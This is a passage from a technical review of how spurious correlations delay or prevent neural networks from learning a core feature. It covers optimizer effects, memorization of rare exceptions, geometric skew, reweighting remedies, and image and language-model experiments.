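The Boolean runs used SGD, whose steps shrink along with the gradient. Adam divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the typical size of that weight's gradient. If the correlation shrinks every core gradient to 4 percent of its normal size, the divisor shrinks by the same factor and the step stays the same. With exact gradients, Adam could therefore eliminate the delay caused by smaller gradients.

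Real batches are noisy, and Adam's estimate of the typical size includes the noise. The noise shrinks only by the square root of 4p(1−p), as calculated earlier, so where it dominates, the useful part of Adam's step shrinks by the square root as well. This would give the following delay factors:

| p | SGD, 1/(4p(1−p)) | Adam with noisy batches, 1/√(4p(1−p)) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 0.99 | 25 | 5 |
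| 0.999 | 250 | 16 |

By this estimate, Adam would change the growth from 1/ε to 1/√ε. The argument is rough and considers only one mechanism, ignoring any other effects Adam has on the competition between the two features.

The closest evidence on timing concerns rare classes. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* describes an experiment on handwritten digits with about 10,000 added classes of five images each, which made up half of the data. Gradient descent made almost no progress on the rare half, while Adam made progress on both halves. Every step used the whole dataset, so the slow progress was not caused by batches that lacked rare examples. In a related test, sign descent performed much like Adam, while rescaling the whole gradient helped less. But examples that contradict a spurious cue share their weights with the majority, so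 the result may not apply to them.

*The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared Adam and SGD on the staircase task, with a core feature of degree 8, a single-bit cue and an agreement of 0.9. The learning rate was tuned separately for each optimizer, and results were averaged over five runs. At the end of training, a classifier refitted to the last layer recovered the core feature with a correlation of 0.95 after Adam and 0.51 after SGD. With a different weight initialization, the correlations were 0.94 and 0.75. Networks trained with either optimizer learned the cue early, but those trained with Adam then quickly forgot it.

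That is a large advantage, though it comes from a single level of agreement and a fixed set of 10,000 examples, and it measures how much of the core feature was decodable, not how long it took. Vasudeva and colleagues did vary agreement on the Dominoes images, with cars and trucks as the core feature. The table gives worst-group accuracy for one network, a ResNet-18:

| Agreement | Optimizer | Network's own output | After refitting the last layer |
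|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | SGD | 0.8% | 71% |
| 0.95 | Adam | 14.2% | 85% |
| 0.99 | SGD | 0.0% | 60% |
| 0.99 | Adam | 0.2% | 71% |

Adam made the core feature easier to decode at both correlation levels, but its advantage in the network's own output nearly disappeared at 0.99. These are final accuracies after up to 500 epochs on a fixed dataset, so they cannot show whether Adam would have needed more time or more exceptions to the correlation.

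Making features grow at more equal speeds can also hurt. Muon, a recent optimizer, equalizes the size of its update across the different directions of a weight matrix. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, tested it on handwritten digits that each carried an extra pixel whose position also identified the label. They varied the pixel's brightness and kept its agreement with the label perfect. With a dim pixel, SGD reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon on digits without the pixel, because SGD learned the digit first while Muon learned both features together. With a bright pixel, Muon did better. Such an optimizer therefore helps when SGD would have learned the cue first, as in the parity task, and can hurt when SGD would have learned the core feature first.

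None of these experiments measures how long the core feature takes to learn at several levels of agreement. It is also unknown whether the steep rise above 0.8 persists with a different optimizer, though the Boolean task is small enough to test this with little compute.

### Learning rate and weight decay

A larger learning rate is the simplest way to make up for a smaller gradient, but instability usually limits how large it can be. This limit is severe with rare classes, because the frequent classes set the largest safe step. It is less severe once a network has learned a cue, because the curvature of the logistic loss, which determines how large a step is safe, also falls to 4p(1−p) of its initial value on every example, majority or minority. In principle, one could then raise the learning rate by a factor of 1/(4p(1−p)), and batch noise would become the main obstacle.

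Barsbey and colleagues indirectly support larger steps. Across several datasets and architectures, networks trained with larger learning rates were more accurate on test data without the correlation. They attribute an important part of the effect to exceptions to the correlation that the network misclassifies with confidence. These exceptions produce the largest gradients, so a high learning rate makes the weights change a lot in response to them. But these results concern accuracy, and a network can end up more accurate without having learned the core feature sooner.

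Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, works in the opposite direction. Qiu and colleagues note in a footnote to the first version of their paper that the network cannot learn the core feature above a certain strength of regularization. This limit could depend on agreement because the correlation shrinks the gradient. Suppose the core weights grow in proportion to their size, and weight decay shrinks them at a tenth of the rate at which they would grow without the correlation. They can then grow only while 4p(1−p) exceeds 0.1, or up to p = 0.974. Beyond that point the network never learns the core feature, however many fresh examples it sees. This would be a genuine threshold, but it cannot explain the rise near 0.8, because the standard Boolean runs used no weight decay.

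## Finite datasets and the number of contradicting examples

If learning time grows as 1/ε, a model must train on the same number of exceptions, counting repeats, at every ε. That number was about 870 for the linear model with equal features, trained with a learning rate of 0.1 on batches of 64. A stream of fresh data will supply 870 different exceptions, however rare they are. A fixed dataset of n examples contains about k = εn exceptions, so the model has to train on the same ones repeatedly. The table shows the effect for n = 10,000.

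| Agreement p | Expected exceptions k | Chance that a random sample has none, about e^(−εn) | Showings of each exception needed for 870 encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1,000 | practically 0 | 0.87 |
| 0.99 | 100 | practically 0 | 8.7 |
| 0.999 | 10 | 0.005% | 87 |
| 0.9999 | 1 | 37% | 870 |

The count k also varies by chance. At p = 0.999, a random sample of 10,000 usually contains between 4 and 17 exceptions, so k can differ fourfold between two datasets drawn from the same source.

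A repeated exception can strengthen the training signal for the core feature as much as a new one, but it doesn't help rule out other ways of fitting the exceptions. Hackstein and Bender (2025), in *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations*, calculate that a feature that is on or off at random, regardless of the class, has the same value in all n examples of a class with probability 2^(1−n). By the same reasoning, an irrelevant binary feature separates k exceptions perfectly with probability 2^(1−k). For k = 10 this is 1 in 512, so out of 10,000 irrelevant features about 20 would fit all ten exceptions, even if the same ten were shown 87 times. For k = 100 there would almost certainly be none.

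### Memorizing the exceptions

A model with enough spare capacity can fit each exception even without a coincidence, by using details that no other example shares, such as the pebbles around one cow on sand. Puli and colleagues' linear classifier did this with random noise.

Once the model has memorized the exceptions, their residuals are close to zero, so they contribute almost no gradient towards learning the core feature. The majority's gradient then fades too, because the exceptions no longer limit the cue's contribution to the output and the majority residuals can shrink towards zero. A delay in learning the core feature can therefore become a permanent failure to learn it.

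*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024) illustrates both outcomes in a small classification task. In one scenario, the model first learns the spurious cue, then shifts its decision boundary to the core feature and classifies new minority examples correctly. In the other, it fits the minority training examples using features specific to each one, so training no longer pushes it to learn the core feature.

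A linear model illustrates what determines which of these outcomes occurs. In this model, the core feature is ±1 and the cue is ±2. Each example also has its own random noise vector with squared length σ² = 400. The noise has so many dimensions that the vectors of different examples are nearly perpendicular, so the model can memorize each example separately through its weights on the noise.

While the model gets an exception badly wrong, the exception's residual is close to 1, and the memory raises its margin at a speed of σ²/n. The core and cue weights, which all examples share, raise the margin of every exception at about 3.2k/n, from the formula for strong cues in the linear analysis. Both speeds are proportional to 1/n, so only the count k affects which is faster. They are equal at k = 125.

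Numerical solution of the training equations for n = 10,000 gives these times, measured as steps times learning rate:

| k | ε | Fresh data: exceptions correct | Fixed data: training exceptions correct | Fixed data: new exceptions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 9 | 8 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 140 | 60 | about 4 million |
| 10 | 0.001 | 1,800 | 120 | never |

With 1,000 exceptions, the fixed dataset works almost as well as fresh data. With 100, the model fits its training exceptions in about 4 epochs (at a learning rate of 0.1 and batches of 64), but it needs roughly 250,000 epochs to get new exceptions right.

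Infinite training leads to the maximum-margin classifier, the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1. Let u be the cue's contribution to the output on a majority example. If n is much larger than σ², the majority examples barely use their memory, so the core feature has to contribute the remaining 1 − u. On an exception the cue subtracts u, and the memory has to make up 2u. For a cue of size B, the squared size of the weights is

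(1 − u)² + u²/B² + 4k·u²/σ²

which is smallest at

u = 1/(1 + 1/B² + 4k/σ²)

The memory does nothing for a new exception, whose margin is 1 − 2u. This is positive only if

k > (σ²/4) · (1 − 1/B²)

or 75 exceptions for the values above. With fewer than that, further training makes the classifier more confidently wrong about new exceptions, and adding majority examples makes almost no difference. Slightly above the threshold, the margin on new exceptions does grow, but at k = 100 only like 0.11 · log t. This explains the 4 million.

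*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) looks for such a memory in deep networks. It attributes the gap between high training accuracy and poor test accuracy on minority examples to a small portion of neurons that memorize those examples.

### Model size and the cost of memorizing

This idea comes mainly from Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020). In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, they trained models of increasing size with a loss that gave each group the same total weight, so the rarity of the exceptions no longer reduced their total gradient. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits with hair color as the label and gender as the cue, the narrowest network had an error of 25.6 percent on its worst group. Wide networks fitted the whole training set but had errors above 60 percent on that group,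 even though their average error was lower.

On synthetic data with 3,000 examples and p = 0.9, worst-group error followed the same pattern, rising from 28.5 percent for the best small model to about 55 percent for large ones. Replacing the cue with uninformative noise, or balancing the groups, made larger models do better than small ones. Larger size therefore hurt only when the cue was informative and the minority group was small.

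This finding concerns training that reweights the minority group, and *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) describes it the same way. Under ordinary training, Sagawa and colleagues found high worst-group error at every model size.

Their explanation is that large models tend to learn the solution that requires memorizing the fewest examples. In the synthetic data, the core feature consists of 100 noisy numbers, and even the best classifier that uses only these numbers gets 16 percent of examples wrong, or about 480. A model relying on the core feature would have to memorize at least that many examples, while a model relying on the nearly noiseless cue would have to memorize only the 300 exceptions. By this rough count, models would switch from the cue to the core feature once exceptions reached about 16 percent of the data.

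Sagawa and colleagues prove a version of this for a linear model with one core number, one cue number and many noise dimensions. Some solution that uses the cue has a squared weight norm of at most a constant plus a multiple of k, while every solution that uses only the core feature has a squared norm of at least a multiple of n. If there are at least 100 exceptions, they make up at most 1 in 2,001 examples, and the cue is nearly noiseless, then the maximum-margin classifier has an error of at least two thirds on its worst group.

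In this theorem the outcome depends on the share ε, whereas in the calculation with a noiseless core feature it depended on the count k. A classifier that relies on a noisy core feature must memorize a fixed fraction of all examples, so the number it must memorize grows with the dataset. Even a million exceptions would be too few in a dataset of three billion examples. Nagarajan and colleagues asked whether the maximum-margin classifier can rely on the cue even when the core feature completely determines the label.

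### Geometric skew

They answer that it can, if fitting more examples with the core feature takes larger weights. Let ‖w_all‖ be the size of the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of 1 using only the core feature, which may have many dimensions. Let ‖w_min‖ be the same quantity for the exceptions alone.

A model can fit the dataset using only the core feature, with weights of norm ‖w_all‖. It may need smaller weights if it also uses the cue. With a cue of size 1 and a weight of 1 on it, every majority example has a margin of at least 1, provided that the core part does not lower it. The contradicting examples start at a margin of −1, so the core part has to raise them by 2, which takes weights of norm 2‖w_min‖. The squared norm of this solution is 1 + 4‖w_min‖², compared with ‖w_all‖² for the core-only solution. If ‖w_all‖ = 10 and ‖w_min‖ = 3, the squared norm is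 37 with the cue and 100 without it.

This difference in cost is the geometric skew. With κ = ‖w_min‖/‖w_all‖, Theorem 1 of Nagarajan and colleagues bounds the cue's weight in the maximum-margin classifier, in its informal version, by

1 − 2√κ ≤ w_s ≤ 1/κ − 1

As the exceptions become fewer, κ falls and the lower bound approaches 1. Reversing the cue then lowers a margin of 1 to about −1. When there is no skew, κ = 1 and the upper bound is zero. The proof supports a stronger lower bound of about 1 − 2κ when ‖w_all‖ is large, which at κ = 0.1 gives 0.8 instead of the stated bound's 0.37. Since gradient descent on separable data converges to this classifier, training never removes the cue, however long it runs. The effect of statistical skew does disappear in the limit, but extremely slowly.

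The theorem assumes that the required weights grow with the number of examples. The paper tests this assumption on handwritten digits and small photographs. For maximum-margin classifiers, the weights grew with the number of examples, tested on up to 6,400 digits. For neural networks, the paper measures how far the weights move from their initial values, and this distance also grew. It leveled off when the learning rate decayed, but the shrinking steps could explain that. Nagarajan and colleagues suspect that larger datasets contain rarer and harder examples, but they leave the explanation open.

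How the weights grow with the number of examples determines whether the number of exceptions or their share of the dataset matters. In the noise model above, κ is about 0.16 for 10 exceptions, 0.46 for 100 and 0.86 for 1,000, and it hardly changes if n increases further, because ‖w_all‖ has stopped growing. If the weights kept growing as the square root of the number of examples, κ would equal √ε at every dataset size, so collecting more data with the same ε would not weaken the lower bound.

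Nagarajan and colleagues also tried a very small k on a dataset for predicting people's obesity level from their habits and measurements. A maximum-margin classifier trained on the original data classified the entire test set correctly. They then selected 581 examples in which using public transport agreed with the label and 10 in which it did not. A classifier trained on this selection scored 99.5 percent on test examples that followed the correlation and 57.2 percent on those that contradicted it. The share and the count of contradicting examples both fell, so this experiment can't separate their effects.

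A model can be less accurate on a rare group even when the feature that defines the group does not predict the label. In another of their experiments, about 20 of the 18,000 training photographs of cats and dogs were greenish and the rest were bluish, and color was unrelated to the animal. Accuracy dropped by more than 20 percentage points when all the test images were greenish. The drop was smaller when a tenth of the training images were greenish.

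### Copying the majority

The duplication experiment mentioned earlier changed ε but not the set of distinct points. Nagarajan and colleagues started with 30,000 handwritten digits and made two versions of each, one with an added image channel that agreed with the label and one with a channel that contradicted it. In this control set of 60,000 images, the cue is uncorrelated with the label. They then added 270,000 copies of majority images, so that majority images outnumbered minority images 10 to 1. The copies leave the maximum-margin classifier unchanged, so the enlarged set has no geometric skew.

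The network trained on the enlarged set lost more accuracy when the researchers reversed the cue or changed its strength at test time. A similar experiment on color photographs, with 5,000 distinct images and a colored line as the cue, gave the same result.

Too little training on the exceptions can't explain this, because both digit networks were trained on each exception 50 times over the paper's standard 50 epochs. They differed only in how often they were trained on the majority images. The four-point linear model predicts the same effect. In that model, the margin on the exceptions depends only on how often the model is trained on them, so it would be equal in both runs. The extra majority examples raise the majority margin, and the cue's weight climbs to about 1.15 instead of staying at zero.

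The control network for the photographs was not completely robust to changes in the cue either, although its training set had neither kind of skew. Nagarajan and colleagues suspect additional causes specific to neural networks. The digit experiment had 30,000 distinct exceptions, so it also can't show what happens when k is small.

### Boolean tasks with a fixed dataset

The converse experiment keeps ε fixed and limits the number of distinct examples. Qiu and colleagues did this by rerunning their Boolean tasks on fixed datasets. The parity runs that varied agreement used 40,000 examples, which include 4,000 exceptions at p = 0.9 and would include 400 at p = 0.99. High agreement significantly impaired the final result, whereas with fresh data the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly even at p = 0.99.

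Further parity runs used a fixed dataset of 20,000 examples and varied the complexity of the cue. Many ended with a low core correlation, and the outcome depended heavily on the random initial weights. Learning times also varied widely by chance when the network trained on fresh data, but even the slow runs eventually learned the core feature. With a fixed dataset, unlucky initial weights can prevent the network from learning it at all.

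The staircase task gave more consistent results, and again higher agreement led to worse final performance. The paper reports figures for one difficult version, in which the core feature had degree 14 and the cue degree 10, with 60,000 training examples and p = 0.9. The final core correlation was 0.56, compared with 0.76 when the network was trained without the spurious correlation. These values correspond to 78 and 88 percent accuracy on balanced data. Refitting the last layer on balanced data raised the core correlation only to 0.62, so most of the drop came from the features the network had learned.

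Since even the uncorrelated run fell well short of 1, the dataset was already too small for this core feature, and the cue made the shortage worse. Memorization is probably not the whole explanation. With the paper's default of 100 hidden neurons, the network would have only a few thousand weights, hardly enough to store 6,000 exceptions. The 400 exceptions in the parity task at 0.99 would be much easier to store. Qiu and colleagues track core correlation over time, which alone isn't enough to tell whether a network has memorized its exceptions or is still learning slowly.

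### Upweighting the exceptions

Multiplying the loss on each exception by p/ε, or showing it that many times as often, gives the two groups equal total weight. This restores the exceptions' gradient but adds no distinct examples, so it tests whether weak gradients are the only problem. Weak gradients are the only problem in the four-point model, so upweighting removes the delay completely. Nagarajan and colleagues recommend oversampling the exceptions for this reason to remedy statistical skew.

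In a model that can memorize, upweighting the exceptions also speeds up their memorization. In the noise model with equal group weights, the core feature initially raises every margin at a speed of 0.5, while the memory raises the margin of each exception at a speed of 100/k, where k is the number of exceptions. This speed is 0.1 with 1,000 exceptions, 1 with 100 exceptions and 10 with 10 exceptions. When there are few exceptions, the model fits them almost immediately. The majority examples then have the larger residuals and push the model towards the cue, as they would if there were no exceptions.

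The weights also don't affect the final state, because the maximum-margin classifier depends only on which points are in the dataset. This agrees with Sagawa and colleagues' results, in which upweighting worked for small models that could not fit all the data and failed for large ones. Hackstein and Bender likewise argue that upweighting a small class improves the decision boundary but leaves the shortcut solutions in place.

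Discarding majority examples worked much better for large models. Sagawa and colleagues cut all four groups to the size of the smallest, which left 3.4 percent of CelebA for training. A large network trained on this subset had a worst-group error of 15.1 percent, compared with 25.6 percent for the best small network trained with upweighting on all the data, and average error was about the same. On Waterbirds they kept 4.6 percent, or about 220 images. Only about 110 of the 240 exceptions can have remained, so the improvement came despite a lower k. More recently, Fazla and Hashemi selected a tenth of Waterbirds without using group labels, and ordinary training on that subset improved worst-group accuracy by 11.33 percent.

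Discarding examples to balance the dataset removes the cue's advantage but can't make up for a very small k. In the noise model, a classifier trained on a balanced subset gives the cue no weight. But with 10 exceptions and 10 typical examples, only 5 percent of its output on the training examples comes from the core feature, and the rest comes from memorization. On new examples, it would favor the right answer by a small margin that the noise could easily outweigh.

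Geometric skew needs a different correction. Nagarajan and colleagues propose requiring a larger margin on the exceptions than on the majority. In the noise model, this makes memorization harder because the memory must produce a larger output for every exception.

All of these methods except Fazla and Hashemi's selection require knowing which examples are exceptions. Other methods guess which examples are exceptions by stopping training early and picking those the model still gets wrong. On the difficult staircase task, Qiu and colleagues found little overlap between the guessed and the real exceptions. After oversampling the guessed ones, worst-group accuracy was only 42 percent.

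### Three regimes in n and ε

For a noiseless core feature, the noise model divides the possible datasets into three regimes. The table uses its threshold of 75 exceptions.

| Regime | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed but learned | ε above 0.75% | ε above 0.0075% |
| Memorized | ε from 0.01% to 0.75% | ε from 0.0001% to 0.0075% |
| Usually at most one exception | ε below 0.01% | ε below 0.0001% |

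Well inside the top regime, the online laws hold approximately and the delay grows roughly as 1/ε. Near its lower edge, learning takes far longer than those laws predict, as in the example with 100 exceptions. In the memorized regime, the model fits its training exceptions quickly but never generalizes to new ones. In the bottom regime, the dataset often contains no exceptions. The model then trains at p = 1, even if exceptions exist outside the dataset, and the data provide no evidence for whether to follow the core feature or the cue.

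The value of 75 depends on the assumed noise. In a real network, the threshold would also depend on the architecture, regularization and when training stops. The boundary moves to smaller ε as n grows only if a fixed number of exceptions is enough. If the core feature is noisy, or the required weights keep growing, the boundary stays near a fixed ε, and a larger dataset with the same proportions does not help.

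Where a fixed number of exceptions is enough to prevent memorization, ε can approach zero as the dataset grows, provided that the number of exceptions, k, also grows. With ε = 1/√n, a dataset of 10,000 contains 100 exceptions and a dataset of 1,000,000 contains 1,000, so the larger dataset is safely in the top regime despite its stronger correlation. With ε = 10/n, there are always ten exceptions, and the model memorizes them however large the dataset is.

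## Image and language data

An experiment can show how the delay grows only if it measures learning times at several levels of agreement and has enough distinct exceptions at each level that the network can't memorize them. None of the image and language studies below meets both conditions. Most vary the agreement but record the network's performance only at the end of a fixed run, so a low final accuracy could mean either that the network was still learning the core feature or that it had stopped.

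### Pretrained and randomly initialized image networks

After their Boolean experiments, Qiu and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer image network, on Dominoes and Waterbirds. Some runs started from random weights and others from weights pretrained on ImageNet.

The results depended heavily on whether the networks were pretrained. On Dominoes, with trucks and cars as the core feature, neither raising the agreement nor changing the difficulty of the cue had much effect on the pretrained networks. Their answers also followed the cue less throughout training than those of randomly initialized networks. On Waterbirds, randomly initialized networks never learned the core feature.

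The likely reason is that a pretrained network already represents the core feature. A linear classifier fitted to its last layer can tell trucks from cars before training on Dominoes begins, so training only has to make the output use that information. A randomly initialized network has to learn the feature first, while the spurious cue shrinks the gradient.

Suppose a network fits the cue after 100 steps and would need 1,000 steps to learn the core feature without the correlation. At p = 0.99, the two-stage formula from the gradient analysis gives about 22,800 steps to learn the core feature, a delay factor of 23. If pretraining cuts the 1,000 steps to 120, the formula gives about 600 steps, a delay factor of 5. If pretraining cuts them below 100, the formula gives no delay.

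The linear model suggests a second reason. When both features are available as inputs, a cue weaker than the core feature delays learning only by a limited factor, however rare the exceptions are. Pretraining on a large photograph collection may make the core feature stronger than the cue.

Pretraining doesn't completely protect a network from a spurious correlation. Kirichenko and colleagues' pretrained network still had low worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds at p = 1. Because some of the learning happens during pretraining, experiments with pretrained networks can't show how long a network takes to build a core feature while a spurious cue competes with it.

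The runs from random weights could show this in principle, but Qiu and colleagues present them as curves and give no learning times. Their Boolean criterion, a core correlation of 0.95, would make the learning time infinite at every level of agreement, because the core correlation on Dominoes stayed well below 0.9. There are also few exceptions, because the source collection has only 10,000 truck and car images. That leaves about 500 exceptions at p = 0.95 and 100 at p = 0.99.

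The harm from the spurious correlation is clearer in a harder version of Dominoes, where the core feature distinguishes cats from dogs and the spurious cue distinguishes trucks from cars. The final core correlation was 0.70 without the spurious correlation and 0.375 at p = 0.95, which correspond to 85 and 69 percent accuracy on balanced data. Refitting the last layer on balanced data raised the core correlation at p = 0.95 to 0.55. About half of the loss therefore came from how the output weighted the features, and the rest from the features themselves. On the difficult staircase task, refitting recovered less than a third of the loss.

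The image runs also support an assumption behind the factor 4p(1 − p), that separate parts of the network handle the cue and the core feature. Qiu and colleagues refitted the last layer once to predict the core feature and once to predict the cue, and counted the neurons with large weights in each fit. On Dominoes they found 86 core neurons and 81 cue neurons, with only 5 in both sets. Removing the shared neurons lowered the core score only from 0.804 to 0.800. Waterbirds and CelebA gave similarly small overlaps. These tests covered only the last layer, and the cue and the core feature may still share much of the earlier layers.

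### How long a rare group takes to learn

Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025), in *When majority rules, minority loses*, measure training time for rare groups of examples rather than for exceptions to a cue. In their main measurement, about 3 percent of the images belong to the minority group. They train a ResNet-18, a smaller network than the ResNet-50, on the majority images alone until it converges, and then on all the images until its weights have almost stopped moving closer to the solution for the full dataset.

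The second stage took 469 epochs on average over 30 runs, with a standard deviation of 9.4. The distance between the two solutions was only 0.6 percent of the size of the weights, so a network can be near a solution that works for both groups and still need a long time to reach it.

The figure of 469 epochs applies to an unfavorable start. In a separate comparison, a run that passed through the majority-only solution needed 600 epochs to classify 99 percent of the minority training images correctly, while a run from ordinary random weights needed 140. 100 epochs were enough for 99 percent accuracy on the whole training set.

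#### The lower bound

Bachoc and colleagues also prove a lower bound on training time. It assumes gradient flow and a limit Λ on the curvature of the loss, meaning how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. The gradient is zero at the final solution, so at distance D from it the gradient is at most Λ · D. The distance can therefore shrink no faster than exponentially at rate Λ, and going from distance D₀ to D₁ takes at least

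t ≥ (1/Λ) · log(D₀/D₁)

Bachoc and colleagues apply this bound twice. They first consider a path from the initial weights that reaches the majority-only solution before the full one. The rarer the minority, the closer these two solutions are, so the network has to get very near the full solution to reach the majority-only one. If the minority examples stay similar while their share ε falls, the bound on this first stage grows like log(1/ε).

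The second application concerns the catch-up stage, which starts at the majority-only solution. Reducing the remaining distance to a fraction h of its initial value takes at least (1/Λ) · log(1/h), a bound that doesn't contain the minority share.

Their one-dimensional example shows that catch-up time can level off. The majority loss is x²/2 and the minority loss is a(x − c)²/2, where a small value of a represents a rare minority. The catch-up time is exactly log(1/h)/(1 + a). For h = 1 percent and a learning rate of 0.01, this is about 460 steps, whether a is 0.01 or 0.0001.

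It levels off because the majority loss is curved along the same line, so the majority examples help pull the weight to its final position. After a cue is learned and the majority examples have large margins, however, their loss is nearly flat and they exert little pull in any direction. If the majority loss in the example were completely flat, the catch-up time would again follow the 1/ε law. It would be log(1/h)/a, or 46,000 steps for a = 0.01 and 4.6 million for a = 0.0001.

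The theorem showing that the two solutions are close together does not cover this case, because it requires the majority loss to have no flat directions near its solutions. The lower bound still holds when some directions are flat, but it then barely constrains the waiting time, because the steepest direction determines Λ and the flattest one determines the waiting time. The bound is therefore compatible with saturation, logarithmic growth and growth as 1/ε.

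#### Group imbalance and a cue

A group can be rare without contradicting a spurious cue. One minority group in the paper consists of bluish satellite images, and another is a single class with few photographs. A rare class may need its own features, such as the shape of an animal that appears nowhere else in the data, and the majority examples help little in learning them. Exceptions to a cue share their core feature with the majority, which supplies half of the remaining gradient for that feature. However, a learned cue pushes the prediction for every exception towards the wrong label, which may not happen with a rare class.

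The case closest to a cue is a dataset of census records used to predict income, in which the minority group, high-income women, makes up 3 percent of the training set. After reaching 90 percent overall accuracy, the network needed another 4.16 times that training time to reach 90 percent on this group.

Bachoc and colleagues also varied the size of a minority class in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They kept nine classes at 5,000 training images each and reduced the tenth. The table gives the extra training time for a ResNet-18, measured in the same way as for the census records.

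| Images in the rare class | Share of training set | Extra time to 90% accuracy on that class |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 8.2% | 0% |
| 1,500 | 3.2% | 113% |
| 500 | 1.1% | 164% |
| 50 | 0.11% | 292% |

As the share falls from 3.2 to 0.11 percent, the extra time grows roughly logarithmically, rising by 110 to 130 percentage points for each tenfold drop. If the extra time had grown in proportion to 1/ε from the 3.2 percent row, it would have reached about 3,300 percent in the last row.

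This result does not safely carry over to cues, because the accuracies are for training images and a network can meet the criterion by memorizing 50 photographs. The number of images also falls along with their share of the data. Since 50 images are easier to memorize than 1,500, this could hide a steeper relationship. Larger networks needed less extra time, 145 percent for one with 42 million weights and 450 percent for one with 543,000, as expected if memorization plays a part. Each entry is an average of only three runs.

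In preliminary runs with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, the rare class needed a similar relative increase in training. This result is less encouraging than Adam's advantage in the digit experiment with thousands of rare classes.

### Colored borders

In *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, Truong and Truong (2026) vary how often a cue matches the image's class. They draw a colored border around each CIFAR-10 image and give each of the ten classes its own color. The border has the correct color with probability p. After training a small six-layer network for 200 epochs, they test it on clean images, which have no border.

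| Agreement p | Expected exceptions among 50,000 images | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25,000 | 78% |
| 0.8 | 10,000 | 75% |
| 0.95 | 2,500 | 59% |
| 1.0 | 0 | 10% |

With ten classes, an agreement of 0.5 is already a strong correlation, because a network that uses only the border color gets half of the training images right, compared with 10 percent for guessing. The sweep has no run at p = 0.1, where the border would be unrelated to the class, so the drop from 78 to 59 percent understates the total effect of the cue by an unknown amount.

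Accuracy drops most steeply between 0.95 and 1.0, where it falls to the level of guessing. The theory predicts a sharp difference between few exceptions and none, but the sweep has no point between 0.95 and 1.0. Accuracy might stay near 59 percent until the last few hundred exceptions disappear, or it might already be close to 10 percent at 0.99.

These accuracies were also measured at only one point in training, on images without a cue. Conflict accuracy, measured on images with a border of the wrong color, could be much lower. Architecture matters about as much as agreement does. At p = 0.95, a ResNet-18 with batch normalization, a standard way of rescaling a network's internal signals, reached 78 percent, matching the small network at p = 0.5.

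Truong and Truong propose a law for the delay, based on weight decay slowly shrinking the weights until the network leaves the cue-based solution. The law predicts that the delay is inversely proportional to the strength of weight decay. This prediction failed on these images, with a correlation of −0.43 across seven strengths.

A more serious problem is that the argument for the law contradicts itself. The definition of the setting requires cue-based solutions to have larger weights than solutions based on the core feature, but the explanation of why networks learn the cue first depends on cue-based solutions having smaller weights. If their weights were smaller, weight decay would keep the network at the cue instead of moving it away. The border sweep is useful evidence even without the law, but it doesn't support any formula for the delay.

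### Language models

In *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) asked what share of training examples must be exceptions to a cue for a language model to stop relying on it. They fine-tuned BERT, an early pretrained language model, to answer questions about a passage. One cue was the answer's position in the first sentence, and another was a particular word in the correct option of a multiple-choice question.

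The researchers varied the share of exceptions from 0 to 100 percent and kept the training set at 5,000 questions for one task and 4,000 for the other. The model did equally well on questions where the cue worked and questions where it failed when the share of exceptions was 70 percent for the first-sentence cue, 80 percent for the telltale word, and 90 percent for the overlap in wording between option and passage. For two other cues, the scores almost never became equal.

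These numbers measure something different from the theory, so they don't show that far more exceptions are needed than the theory requires. At 70 percent, most of the training data contradicts the cue, so the correlation has reversed. If questions without a helpful cue are harder, a model that ignores the cue will still score lower on them, and only a reversed correlation can close the gap. The experiment also reports final scores for a pretrained model, not learning time.

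The models needed the fewest exceptions for the cues they learned most readily. This conflicts with the Boolean experiments, where easier cues did more damage, and with earlier work on grammatical tasks, cited by Shinoda and colleagues, where easier cues needed more exceptions. Each cue divides the questions differently, so differences in question difficulty could explain the conflict.

Their runs without any exceptions show that a model can learn one cue first and end up using another. In the multiple-choice task, the models followed overlap in wording early on, then came to rely more on the telltale word after hundreds of steps. In the task where models pick the answer out of the passage, RoBERTa did better than BERT on questions where none of the cues worked. The two models have the same architecture but different pretraining, so the starting weights influenced the result, as they did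 with images.

Fine-tuning experiments on Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, bear more directly on the difference between the share and the count of exceptions. The model learned to separate two classes of text that differed in two features, such as Spanish computer code and English prose. Tests on Spanish prose and English code showed which feature it had learned to use. Each of 37 features was given a single strength score, and the scores predicted which feature the model would use in 92 percent of the pairs not used to fit them.

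The main runs used p = 1, so they show which feature the model relies on, but not how long it takes to learn the other. In further runs, the training data included exceptions labeled according to the weaker feature. Their effect depended on their number, not their share of the data. This fits the noise model, in which a fixed number of exceptions is enough to prevent memorization. The evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the experimenters thought at least one of their conclusions was probably wrong.

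Naming the weaker feature in the prompt also shifted the fine-tuned model towards that feature in most cases. The training examples were unchanged, so the strength of a feature in a language model depends on more than the data. A law for the learning delay fitted with one prompt might not hold with another.

Common language benchmarks are even harder to interpret. MultiNLI is a test of whether one sentence follows from another, and CivilComments is a collection of online comments labeled for toxicity. Qiu and colleagues point out that the cue in these datasets is often part of the meaning. For example, removing a negative word can change what a sentence says. Human annotators also disagree about some labels, so no core feature fully determines them.

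### A cue for using a tool

In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a cue that affects an agent's actions. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to train a language model with 7 billion weights that could search the web or run Python code. The training set had 500 factual questions, for which search is useful, and 500 mathematics problems, for which it is not. In the experiment that varied agreement, the cue was an instruction to put the final answer between tags.

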